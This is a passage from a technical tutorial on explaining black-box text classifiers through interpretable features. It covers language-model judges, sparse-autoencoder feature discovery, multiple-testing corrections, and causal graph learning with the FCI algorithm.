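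Other features are *true-or-false rules* that a computer can execute, such as whether a comment is entirely in lower case. The computer applies these rules without error, but a rule may not match its name. The rule for emojis checks for emoji characters, so it misses a smiley typed with a colon and a bracket. The rule for mentions of religion checks for a placeholder that the dataset's creators substituted for the names of religions, so it misses any name they overlooked. A comment counts as being in the active voice if a program finds no passive sentence in it, so "Happy Birthday to you too!!" counts as active even though it has no verb.

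*Word lists* are less exact. To count joyful words, Robeer and colleagues used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, described in *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013). Paid online workers judged whether words were associated with each of eight emotions, including joy. Mohammad (2020) explains in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* that a word can convey an emotion through its core meaning or only through its connotations. A "joy word" is therefore a word that people associate with joy, and its presence doesn't mean that the writer feels joy.

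The volunteers judged each sense of a word separately, but the published list has one entry per word, which combines the emotions of all its senses (*From Once Upon a Time to Happily Ever After*, 2013). If people associate "present" with joy because of gifts, the word will also count as joyful in "at present". The candidate words came from a 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus, so the list probably lacks much of the slang on Reddit.

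*Human annotation* can capture properties that no list or simple rule can, such as irony, but it is slow and annotators disagree. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.872 between two people who analysed the structure of spoken stories. Even expert labels contain mistakes. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues rechecked the existing labels of 318 English clauses in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) and found two errors and 15 arguably ambiguous cases. If only one person has annotated a feature, nobody can tell how much the labels reflect that person's opinion.

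### Features judged by a language model

An analyst can now describe a feature in a sentence and ask a language model whether each text has it. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a text and ten such descriptions, and the model returned a one or a zero for each. They used the answers to train a readable classifier rather than to explain an existing one, but the features are measured the same way for either purpose.

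Unlike a word list, a language model can use context. In one of Tichý and colleagues' nine tasks, models had to recognise particular nouns in Middle English, in which "loues" could be a form of "loaf" or of "love". All but one of the models were right more than 95% of the time, and the best exceeded 99%. An experienced postgraduate student scored 93% and a professor 99%.

On short extracts from film reviews, 92% to 95% of the models' sentiment judgements matched the reference labels. Many of the mismatches were debatable. The reference label for "light, cute and forgettable" was positive, while two models called it negative because of the last word. The reference labels also came from the rating of the whole review, so a model can read an extract correctly and still disagree with its label. Tichý and colleagues suggest treating such percentages as agreement between annotators rather than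 as accuracy.

Results are worse for some tasks and models. In the Mandarin study, the best model's agreement with human annotators was 0.794, below the 0.872 between humans. When Tichý and colleagues asked models whether Old English nouns were singular or plural, the best scored about 98% and a small one 61%. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that seven models, some of them very small, struggled to annotate descriptions of rituals. Costs vary even more, from $0.00002 to $0.28 per judgement in Tichý and colleagues' tests. At those prices, judging 24 features separately on all 5,027 Reddit comments would cost between about $2 and $34,000.

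A feature can be accurate on most texts and still give a misleading explanation. Suppose a judge correctly detects a feature in a share *s* of the texts that have it, and correctly reports its absence in a share *c* of the texts that don't. If these shares are the same whatever label the classifier gave, then

measured gap = (s + c − 1) × true gap

where the gap is the difference in the feature's rate between two groups of texts. With both shares at 90%, a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16. The analyst will underestimate the feature's importance and may miss it altogether.

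Errors that depend on the classifier's label can do more damage. Suppose 20% of comments are sarcastic, both among those the classifier labels "negative" and among the rest. The judge's only mistake is to find sarcasm in 10% of the "negative" comments that have none. It will then report sarcasm in 28% of "negative" comments and 20% of the others. If half the comments are "negative", this judge is 96% accurate, yet it reports an 8-point difference that doesn't exist.

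Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors like these lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models do 37 annotation tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with small ones. Missed effects were more common than false ones. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But differences in accuracy explained only a small part of the risk, and wording the prompt carefully made almost no difference. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction.

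### A reading grade below zero

A feature can have a familiar name and a precise definition and still make an explanation unreadable. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, one of Robeer and colleagues' features, estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "You have a nice bro." has five words and five syllables, so its Flesch–Kincaid grade is −1.8. Anyone can check the calculation, but the result doesn't correspond to any school grade. The formula suits longer passages, and most Reddit comments are short.

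The grade also depends by definition on other features in the same explanation. A comment with 12 words, 16 syllables and one sentence has a grade of 4.8. Splitting it into three sentences lowers the grade to 1.7 without changing a word. If the counts of words, sentences and syllables all stay fixed, the grade can't change at all. A reader who learns that a lower grade favours the label "neutral" therefore doesn't know whether the classifier responds to shorter sentences, shorter words or both. Reporting average sentence length and average word length separately would make this clear. (Features that fix one another's values also upset the programs that infer causal graphs, so Sani and colleagues exclude them.)

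### Joy words, forums and false explanations

A feature that counts words associated with joy will count "happy" in both "I'm not happy" and the ironic "So happy my train is late again", if "happy" is on its word list. Both counts are correct, and an analyst can still accurately report that comments with more joy words are more often labelled "positive". The explanation becomes false when the analyst shortens "words associated with joy" to "joy" and concludes that the classifier recognises joyful comments.

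The mismatch can be useful. An analyst could count joy words and also ask a language model whether the writer expresses joy. On comments where the two measures disagree, such as "I'm not happy", the classifier's outputs would show which measure it follows more closely.

Feature names written by a language model need the same scrutiny. One of the features in Butler and colleagues' study of Reddit emotions is "negation followed by positive words indicating sarcasm", with "not great" and "not nice" as examples. But people who call something "not great" are usually criticising it sincerely. An association between this feature and the label "anger" would therefore not show that the classifier detects sarcasm.

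It would be a different mistake to say that Robeer and colleagues' classifier uses the forum. The classifier receives only the text of a comment, so changing the forum in the record without changing the text cannot change the label. The forum and the label may well be strongly associated, because people write differently about dating and about rugby. The forum can even be an indirect cause of the label, by influencing what people write.

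Sani and colleagues' two conditions do not rule out this mistake, because readers understand what a forum is and people can post in a different one. But the forum existed before anyone wrote the comment, so it isn't a function of the text, which the equation for Zᵢ requires. A feature said to drive a classifier has to be in the classifier's input. The forum is still useful for describing whose comments get which label, which may be what someone checking for unfair treatment wants to know.

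### Explaining "positive" by positiveness

Robeer and colleagues also measure *valence*, the average positiveness of a comment's words according to human ratings, and find that it is directly linked to the label "positive". This is close to saying that the classifier calls comments positive because they are positive, but it is not completely circular, because people rated the words one at a time without seeing the classifier's labels. The link could therefore have turned out weak. The link they found also suggests that the classifier follows the tone of individual words, which an analyst can test on comments such as "I'm not happy".

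A feature explains less the closer it comes to the classifier's own task. A language model that judges whether "the writer expresses a positive sentiment" is doing the same task as a sentiment classifier, so a strong association between the feature and the classifier's output shows only that the two models agree. One way to spot such a feature is to ask whether *any* competent classifier would show the same association. If so, the association is evidence that the classifier works, but doesn't explain how it works.

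Circularity is harder to notice when it comes from how the features are measured. Suppose the classifier and the language model that judges the features both mistake a regional dialect for hostility. The classifier labels comments in the dialect "negative", the judge marks them as hostile, and hostility seems to explain the label. This explanation is circular because the judge's marks repeat the classifier's mistake. It is also false, because the classifier is responding to dialect.

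Researchers who build models that predict labels through named concepts call a related problem *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is its measured value, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To apply this to the explanation of a black box, one replaces the correct label Y with the predicted label Ŷ. In the sarcasm example, real sarcasm contained no information about the predicted label, but the judge's version did.

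A second language model used to check the first may miss some of its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A judge from another company may help somewhat. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's high-confidence errors.

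A better check is to have people label the features in a sample of texts. The analyst can then train one simple model to predict the classifier's label Ŷ from the human values, and another to predict it from the judge's values for the same texts. If the judge's values predict Ŷ clearly better, the judge is probably picking up something besides the features it was asked about. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a similar comparison to measure leakage, with the correct labels in place of Ŷ.

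## Choosing a set of features for a task

An analyst can measure almost any property of a text, but an explanation can include only a few. The analyst can choose features by hand, deciding which questions about the classifier to answer and picking features that bear on them. Alternatively, a program can compare texts that got different labels and propose descriptions of what separates them. Features chosen by hand are usually easy to understand, but the analyst may overlook those that most affect the classifier's output. A program can find differences that nobody expected, but some will be accidents of the sample and others will be hard to interpret.

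### Three questions and 24 features

Robeer and colleagues chose their features by hand. They used one group of features to test whether the classifier responds to emotional content, another to test whether superficial properties of a comment affect it, and a third to test whether it responds to words connected with protected groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Task (13) | The forum; any emoji; the average valence, arousal and dominance of the words; the number of words associated with anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust |
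| Robustness (6) | The number of characters, words and sentences; the reading grade; whether every sentence is in the active voice; whether every letter is in lower case |
| Fairness (5) | Whether the comment mentions a person's name; whether it mentions a religion; the number of male, female and non-binary words |

The task features are plausible signs of sentiment. Valence, arousal and dominance are traditional dimensions of a word's emotional meaning: how positive, active and dominant it is. The eight emotions come from a scheme by the psychologist Robert Plutchik. The two kinds of measure overlap but capture different information. A comment with one very joyful word and one very angry word has a middling average valence, yet it counts towards both joy and anger. Including the forum lets us check whether sentiment differs between communities.

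The robustness features should make little difference to a good sentiment classifier, since "i love this" is as positive as "I love this". Robeer and colleagues included length and readability because both had affected earlier sentiment classifiers. A link between length and the label isn't necessarily a fault, though, because people may write more when they complain. Length also affects the emotion features, which are raw counts, so a long comment tends to contain both more joyful words and more angry ones. To tell whether joyful words matter, the analyst has to compare comments of similar length.

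The fairness features are indicators of protected attributes, such as the gendered words "waiter" and "waitress". Because this dataset replaces names and religions with placeholders, the analysis can show whether the classifier responds to the mention of *a* religion, but not whether it treats Muslims and Christians differently. A classifier that runs on ordinary comments, with the names left in, would need a further test. Robeer and colleagues stress that these five features are only an illustration and that the right ones depend heavily on what the classifier is for.

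Adding features makes the statistics less reliable, because the same examples are spread over more combinations. Even if all 24 features were yes-or-no, they would have over 16 million combinations, and the test set has only 5,027 comments, so most combinations would never occur. Sani and colleagues had a similar problem with bird photographs labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Many combinations would have occurred rarely or never, so they merged the attributes into 26 broader ones. For instance, four attributes for the pattern on a bird's back became one feature with a value for each pattern and another for missing information. Merging makes the statistics more reliable but can hide a distinction that the classifier uses. For example, if black, grey and brown are merged into "dark", nobody can discover that the classifier treats brown birds differently.

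Robeer and colleagues check a chosen set of features by measuring its Z-fidelity, which is how well a flexible model can predict the classifier's labels from those features alone. A low value suggests that the set lacks something important, but doesn't show what.

### From sentiment to toxicity

A toxicity filter sorts comments into abusive and acceptable, usually for the moderators of a website. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that such filters may rely on mentions of identity, on context or on strongly negative language. This can lead them to flag harmless comments or to make more mistakes about some groups than others. An analyst who started from these warnings might keep Robeer and colleagues' three groups but change most of their contents:

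| Group | Keep | Drop | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Valence; words associated with anger and disgust | Words associated with anticipation, surprise and trust | Threats; insults aimed at another user; swear words |
| Robustness | Length | Reading grade; active voice; all lower case | All capitals; disguised spellings such as "id1ot"; abuse that the writer only quotes |
| Fairness | Gendered words | The single feature for any religion | Separate features for particular religions, ethnic groups, sexual orientations and disabilities; signs of a dialect |

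Swear words and insults are separate features because people also swear when they are pleased. A filter that flags "that was damn good" is probably responding to the swearing. The feature for quoted abuse would show whether the filter flags victims along with offenders. For example, "he called me an idiot" contains an insult but doesn't insult another user. Measuring this feature requires a human annotator or a language model. The single religion feature has to be split into one feature per religion because a moderator needs to know whether the filter flags comments that mention Islam more often than comments that mention Christianity.

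Like the original set, this one contains only features that somebody thought of. If the filter had learned to flag any comment containing a link, none of these features would reveal it. Feldhus and Kopf raise the same objection to older methods that searched a model's internal parts for a fixed list of concepts, because the model may have learned a concept that isn't on the list.

### Asking a language model what differs

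A program can start from the labels instead. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier over a collection of texts, and separate those it labels "positive", say, from the rest.
2. Show a language model samples from both groups and ask how they differ.
3. Judge many more texts against each proposed difference.
4. Keep the differences that still hold on fresh texts, meaning texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

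Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, began this line of work with the language model GPT-3. They treat a proposed difference, such as "is longer", as a way of comparing two texts, and score it by

CA = E[ h(x₁, x₀) ]

Here x₁ is a random text from the first group, x₀ is a random text from the second, and h is 1 if x₁ fits the description better and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of h over such pairs. If ties count as half, a description unrelated to the groups scores 50%, and a yes-or-no feature scores

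½ + ½ × (rate in the first group − rate in the second)

The score therefore depends on the same gap in rates as a one-versus-rest comparison. If exclamation marks occurred in 60% of "positive" texts and 35% of the rest, their score would be 62.5%.

GPT-3 could take only a short input, so each request contained five samples from each group. Zhong and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell the groups apart, and drew some of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently. GPT-3 generated two proposals for each of 30 sets of samples, for a total of 60. For each proposal, a second language model compared 400 random pairs of texts, and the five highest-scoring proposals became the output.

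They tested the system on 54 two-way classification tasks for which people had described one of the classes. A small version of GPT-3 on its own produced a description close to the human one in 7% of the tasks. Training it for the job and adding the second model raised this to 61%, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%. These models are now several generations old, and current ones can take far more than ten texts at once.

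In seven tasks, the best system's closest description was correlated with the right answer but had a different meaning, much as needing shelter is correlated with an earthquake. Such mistakes matter for explanation because a classifier that responds to earthquakes and one that responds to talk of shelter may label most texts the same way.

The system's description was sometimes better than the human one. Several research groups had used a well-known dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries, which is where the dataset's creators had found the sentences.

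For a collection of spam messages, the system proposed that spam contains more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then took a classifier trained on this collection and gave it ten of their own research messages, all with links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. The proposal came from the correct labels, so only this second step concerned the classifier. To explain a classifier directly, an analyst would use its predicted labels from the start. Zhong and colleagues also note that their second language model was less reliable at spotting hyperlinks than a simple rule, so a language model may be a poor way to measure a feature even when it is the best way to find one.

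### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A language model that reads a few samples may miss a difference that appears only across thousands of texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that uses statistics to search for differences and a language model only to name the results. The method starts from *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers (here 1,536) that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a text. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a person.

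A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that rewrites the embedding e as a new list z, then tries to rebuild e from z:

z = ReLU( TopK( W(e − b) + c ) )

ê = Vz + d

Training adjusts the numbers in W, V, b, c and d to bring the rebuilt embedding ê as close as possible to e. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Because each text can have at most k nonzero entries, an entry tends to represent one recognisable theme, such as food safety in restaurant reviews.

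The second step selects the entries that predict the outcome y. For an explanation of a classifier, yᵢ would be 1 if the classifier labelled text i "positive" and 0 otherwise. The selection method, called Lasso, looks for the weights β that minimise

(1/N) Σ ( yᵢ − zᵢ·β )² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where N is the number of texts. The second term is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. (For yes-or-no outcomes, Movva and colleagues use a logistic version of the formula.) In the third step, a language model reads texts in which a selected entry is high and texts in which it is zero, and describes the difference in words.

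A description never matches its entry perfectly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let S be the difference in the share of "positive" labels between texts with a feature and texts without it. Then

S(description) ≥ S(entry) − δ

δ = ( 1 − min(precision, recall) ) / min( share of texts without the entry, share that don't fit the description )

Precision is how often the entry is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the entry is active. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of texts with an active entry "positive" and 30% of other texts, so S(entry) is 0.30. Suppose also that the description "thanks someone" fits 10% of the texts, with precision and recall both at 85%. Then δ is 0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17, so the rate of "positive" labels is at least 13 percentage points higher among texts that fit the description than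 among those that don't. If precision and recall were both 70%, δ would be 0.33, which is larger than S(entry), so no difference would be guaranteed.

Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to look for text features that predict how many clicks a headline gets, which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to, and what rating a restaurant review gives. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. Of the 60 descriptions HypotheSAEs produced, 45 were statistically significantly associated with the outcome, compared with at most 24 for any of three older methods. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

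The method suits a black-box classifier well, although none of these outcomes was a classifier's prediction. The embeddings come from a separate model, so the analyst doesn't need the classifier's parameters. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so the analyst can train it once and repeat only the selection for each label or new version of the classifier.

An embedding that represents meaning may contain little information about letter case or the number of sentences, so a search for features in it could miss the properties that Robeer and colleagues' robustness group covers. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds often learn different features (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025), so an analyst can train several and trust only the features that recur. Feldhus and Kopf note that feature descriptions written by language models vary with the prompt and are often too broad.

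### Differences within a forum

A real difference between two groups of texts can mislead if a third factor explains it. In Congress, talk of national parks helps to predict a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks aren't a partisan issue. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, use this example to argue for comparing texts that are alike in other respects. Similarly, if people in a Reddit forum about pets mostly write cheerful comments, a search could propose "mentions a dog" as a feature of "positive", even if mentioning a dog makes no difference to the label within any forum.

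Xu and colleagues extend HypotheSAEs so that the analyst can name a variable, such as the forum, and search for differences within its groups. For each text, the program subtracts the forum's average from both the feature and the label:

z̃ = z − (forum average of z)

ỹ = y − (forum average of y)

If the classifier labels 70% of the comments in the pet forum "positive", a "positive" comment there counts as 0.3 and any other as −0.7. Mentioning a dog then no longer appears to predict "positive" just because most comments in that forum get that label. The program also gives extra weight to texts from small forums, so that large ones don't dominate.

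Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of congressional bills in which they had planted known differences. They used an F1 score to measure how well each recovered description picked out the same texts as the planted one. When the relevant topics were rarest, the new method scored 0.53 and ordinary Lasso selection scored 0.23.

This approach fails if a difference changes direction between groups. Swearing might go with "positive" in a forum for jokes and with "negative" in a forum about relationships, and the two could cancel out. To handle this, Xu and colleagues let the weight of each feature vary by group, which raised the score from 0.36 to 0.58 in a second test. This version gave no improvement in the first test, so the analyst has to judge which problem is more likely. Asking GPT-4.1 directly for differences mostly did worse than either approach, even when the prompt included the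 groups.

The evidence from real data is more limited. Four experts rated descriptions of congressional speeches and mathematics lessons for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The five descriptions that only the new method had found averaged 3.1, and the five that only ordinary Lasso had found averaged 2.5. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't discover which variables matter, account for a variable the analyst leaves out, or show that a feature causes the outcome.

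### Sixty candidates and a 5% threshold

A search through many candidates will find apparent differences even where none exist. Suppose an analyst tests 60 proposals, as many as Zhong and colleagues generated for each task, and none is really connected to the label. At the usual 5% threshold, about three will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false discovery is 95%. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that researchers who generate many hypotheses should use tests designed for that many.

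Choosing and testing a feature on the same texts makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 1,000 texts in each group, and every candidate feature has a true rate of 20% in both. About half the time, the largest of the 60 gaps will be at least 4.5 percentage points by chance, even though that feature's expected gap on new texts is zero.

Testing the candidate features on fresh texts removes the bias from having selected them on the same data, but the analyst still has to correct for the number of tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 60 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the probability of any false discovery at or below 5%, but many real differences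 will fail such a strict test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates a few false discoveries in exchange for more true ones. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05 ÷ 60. The largest k that passes marks the cut-off, and every candidate up to that rank survives. On average, at most 5% of the discoveries will then be false, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain harmless ways. Suppose eight of the 60 candidates have p-values below 0.05:

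| Rank | p-value on fresh texts | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 |
| 7 | 0.0130 | 0.0058 |
| 8 | 0.0210 | 0.0067 |

With no correction, the analyst would report all eight candidates. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first five, and Bonferroni keeps only the first two. The correction has to count every candidate the analyst tested, including those left out of the final explanation. Testing the same 60 candidates separately for each of four labels counts as 240 tests.

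A feature can pass the test without being important. With 25,000 texts in each group, a rate of 21% against 20% has a p-value of about 0.006, so it makes sense to require a minimum gap as well. The correction also doesn't help with measurement error. If a language model mislabels "negative" comments as sarcastic, it will make the same mistake on new texts.

The remaining features may also repeat one another, as "thanks someone" and "expresses gratitude" would. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, address this by scoring whole sets. They build a readable classifier from rules that a language model proposes, and choose the set with the highest F1 score after subtracting a small penalty for each rule. A rule that only duplicates another lowers the total because it adds a penalty without improving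 F1. An analyst could choose features for an explanation in the same way, using the black-box classifier's predicted labels as the target.

### Concepts from inside the classifier

If the classifier's parameters are available, an analyst can look for features in its computations. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that does this in four steps. The library splits the classifier in two and records the numbers, called activations, that pass from the first part to the second. It then finds recurring patterns, called concepts, in these activations. Next, it names each concept, either by listing the words and texts that activate it most or by asking a language model. Finally, it estimates how much each concept contributes to each label. Users can have it learn one set of concepts for all labels or a separate set for each.

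Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone uses the library to debug an emotion classifier. The scores for individual words look plausible, but the classifier keeps making mistakes. The concepts for each label then suggest that it doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and further checks show that the label numbering differed between data sources.

Interpreto and HypotheSAEs can both use sparse autoencoders, but Interpreto applies them to the classifier's own activations. This means it can distinguish two classifiers that behave identically, but also that it isn't model-agnostic. Its concepts aren't necessarily contrastive, since the same concept may contribute as strongly to "sadness" as to "fear".

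Ranjbar and colleagues go a step further and build the concepts into the classifier. They add small modules to a language model and train it to make its predictions from the concepts that these modules compute. The result is a new classifier rather than an explanation of an existing one. On the Reddit emotion data, it did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, especially on rare emotions. Ranjbar and colleagues name the concepts only after training, and warn that a name can sound convincing when the evidence for it is weak. They therefore check the names against example texts, and check separately whether removing the concepts changes the prediction. (They abbreviate their method to GCA, which is also Robeer and colleagues' abbreviation for Global Causal Analysis.)

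### Does a person still have to choose?

Sani and colleagues wrote in 2020 that human judgement "may be indispensable" for selecting features. They had looked for automatic ways to extract features from images and found none that suited their purpose. One technique edited an image just enough to change the label, but the edits didn't correspond to anything a person could name and look for in other images. Another needed a list of object categories in advance. Autoencoders and similar methods compressed each image into numbers with no clear meaning. Sani and colleagues concluded that features learned from data tend to be harder to interpret.

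For text, this trade-off is now much weaker, because people are no longer the only source of readable features. HypotheSAEs also starts with an autoencoder, but it ends with descriptions such as "mentions plans to return to the restaurant", which anyone can understand and check in another review. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other tools are better for acting on known ones. The same five researchers created HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in the argument.

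Sani and colleagues gave two reasons for involving people in choosing among the features. The first was to remove features that determine one another, which is the weaker reason because software can detect many such cases. The second was that human choice may be desirable when the purpose is to audit a classifier for bias, and the newer methods have done little to change that.

Choosing features by how well they predict the classifier's labels can leave out rare but important ones. Suppose a toxicity filter flags 10% of all comments but 40% of those that mention a disability, which make up only 0.5% of the total. Mentions of disability then occur in about 2% of flagged comments and 0.3% of the others. On Zhong and colleagues' measure, the feature scores 50.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so it would rank below almost any common feature and miss the top five. Lasso is also likely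 to drop it, because it helps to predict so few labels. Yet the filter is four times as likely to flag these comments as comments in general, and an auditor would certainly want to know that.

An audit also has to report which features make no difference. A search returns only the differences it finds, so if gendered words are missing from the results, they may not matter, the proposals may never have included them, or something else may have ranked higher. If the analyst lists them beforehand, the explanation can include how small the difference was and how precisely it was measured.

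Even deciding whether two texts differ can take judgement. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), a paper on variety in language models' answers, one participant described stories with different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether they counted as similar. The answer depends on what the comparison is for. Zhong and colleagues likewise let the people responsible for a classifier decide whether a correlation is a fault.

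Hand-chosen features and machine search work well together if the analyst keeps them separate. The analyst writes the hand-chosen list before looking at any of the texts, then can use one batch for the machine search and a second for testing, and reports the result for every feature on the list. With 24 features and one label, the Bonferroni threshold for the list is about 0.002, more than twice the threshold for 60 machine proposals. The analyst can then add the proposals that pass their own correction, after someone has read them, removed duplicates and replaced the language model's judgements with a simple rule wherever one is adequate.

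## Learning a causal graph over the features

Comments with an emoji may get the label "positive" more often than other comments even if the classifier ignores emojis. Suppose its output depends on joyful words, along with other things that have nothing to do with emojis, and that people who use joyful words also tend to use emojis. A sample of 1,000 comments might then look like this:

| | "Positive" among comments with an emoji | "Positive" among comments without one |
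|---|---|---|
| With a joyful word | 192 of 240 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| Without a joyful word | 24 of 120 (20%) | 96 of 480 (20%) |
| All comments | 216 of 360 (60%) | 224 of 640 (35%) |

Overall, the label "positive" is 25 percentage points more common among comments with an emoji, but the gap disappears when we compare comments that are alike in joyful words. An analyst who never measured joyful words would see only the bottom row and might conclude that emojis cause the label.

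Sani and colleagues' method starts with a table in which each row contains one text's measured features and predicted label. An existing algorithm turns the table into a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph separates features that may influence the label from features that merely correlate with it because of something missing from the table.

### Explanation as making a difference

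Some older philosophical accounts treated explanation as deduction from laws or as a matter of probability. These accounts have trouble with the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, although either can be calculated from the other if the sun's position is known. They also count irrelevant facts as explanations. For example, a rock that nobody watered isn't alive, but the lack of water doesn't explain why.

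Woodward's theory avoids both problems because it requires that an intervention on the feature Z would change the label Ŷ. In symbols, for some pair of values z and z′,

P( Ŷ | do(Z = z) ) ≠ P( Ŷ | do(Z = z′) )

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation means setting the feature to a value instead of selecting texts that already have it. In the example, 60% of the comments with an emoji are "positive". If someone added an emoji to every comment, the share would be 44%, the same as in the whole sample now, because the classifier ignores emojis.

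Editing the texts would test this directly. Sani and colleagues try to learn as much as possible from texts as people wrote them.

### How can there be a confounder?

A classifier computes its label only from the text, so there is no confounding between the full input X and the label, as Sani and colleagues acknowledge. Confounding arises when the analyst replaces the text with a short list of features. For example, if the list includes emojis but not joyful words, then joyful words are an unmeasured confounder, because they influence the label and tend to appear with emojis.

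A 2023 version of their paper describes the process as a chain:

Y → Z* → X → Ŷ

The correct label Y causes a full set of features Z*, which produce the input X, and the classifier computes Ŷ from X. The analyst measures only some of Z*. For example, a happy writer uses both joyful words and smileys. If the classifier responds only to the words, smileys will still correlate with its output, because both come from the writer's mood.

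In the 2020 version, the features are instead functions of the input. Taken literally, this means that no feature is a cause, because the text determines the label and a feature such as the number of sentences is only computed from the text. Sani and colleagues therefore describe the graph as an "intentionally coarse approximation" to what the classifier does. In both versions, an arrow from "joyful words" to the label means in practice that changing those words in a text would change the probability of the label.

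The classifier's label can't cause the text's features, because the text exists before the classifier reads it. Sani and colleagues give the algorithm this rule in advance and otherwise let any feature influence any other.

### Holding a feature fixed

Two variables A and B are *conditionally independent* given a set of variables S, written A ⊥ B | S, if knowing A does not change the probability of B among texts with the same values on S. In the table above, emojis and the label are dependent overall but independent given joyful words.

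Sani and colleagues use a χ² (chi-squared) test, which compares the observed counts with those expected under independence. Of the 400 comments with a joyful word, 240 have an emoji and 320 are "positive", so the expected number with both is 240 × 320 ÷ 400 = 192, which matches the observed number. In the whole sample, about 158 are expected but 216 are observed. The test adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over all the cells of the table and checks whether the total is too large to be due to chance.

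Patterns of independence contain some information about causes. Three possible arrangements of A, B and C are

A → B → C  A ← B → C  A → B ← C

In the chain on the left and the fork in the middle, A and C are dependent until one holds B fixed, so independence tests can't tell the two apart. In the arrangement on the right, called a *collider*, A and C are independent until one holds B fixed, and then become dependent. Suppose that comments are long either because they tell a story or because they quote another comment, and that stories and quotations are otherwise unrelated. Among long comments, one that contains no quotation probably tells a story. Chains and forks can't produce this pattern, so one can use it to work out which way some of the arrows point.

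### Fast Causal Inference, step by step

Sani and colleagues use the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm. An older, related algorithm, PC, assumes that the table includes every common cause of its variables. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2011), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, show how this assumption can mislead. Suppose that A and C are independent and both correlate with B. PC outputs a graph in which A and C both cause B, but a hidden common cause of A and B and another of B and C would produce the same pattern. FCI allows for that possibility.

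An edge in FCI's graph has a mark at each end: an arrowhead, a tail (a plain line) or an open mark, written ∘, which means "undecided". The algorithm works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with the edge ∘–∘.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first with nothing held fixed, then holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. When a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the set of variables held fixed.
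3. Find every A–B–C in which A and C are no longer joined. If B was not in the set that made A and C independent, B is a collider, so put arrowheads at B on both edges.
4. Test again with larger sets. When there are hidden factors, making two variables independent may require holding fixed a variable that isn't a neighbour of either. The arrowheads from step 3 narrow down the candidates. After deleting any further edges, erase the arrowheads and look for colliders again.
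5. Apply a list of rules that replace open marks with arrowheads or tails until no rule applies.

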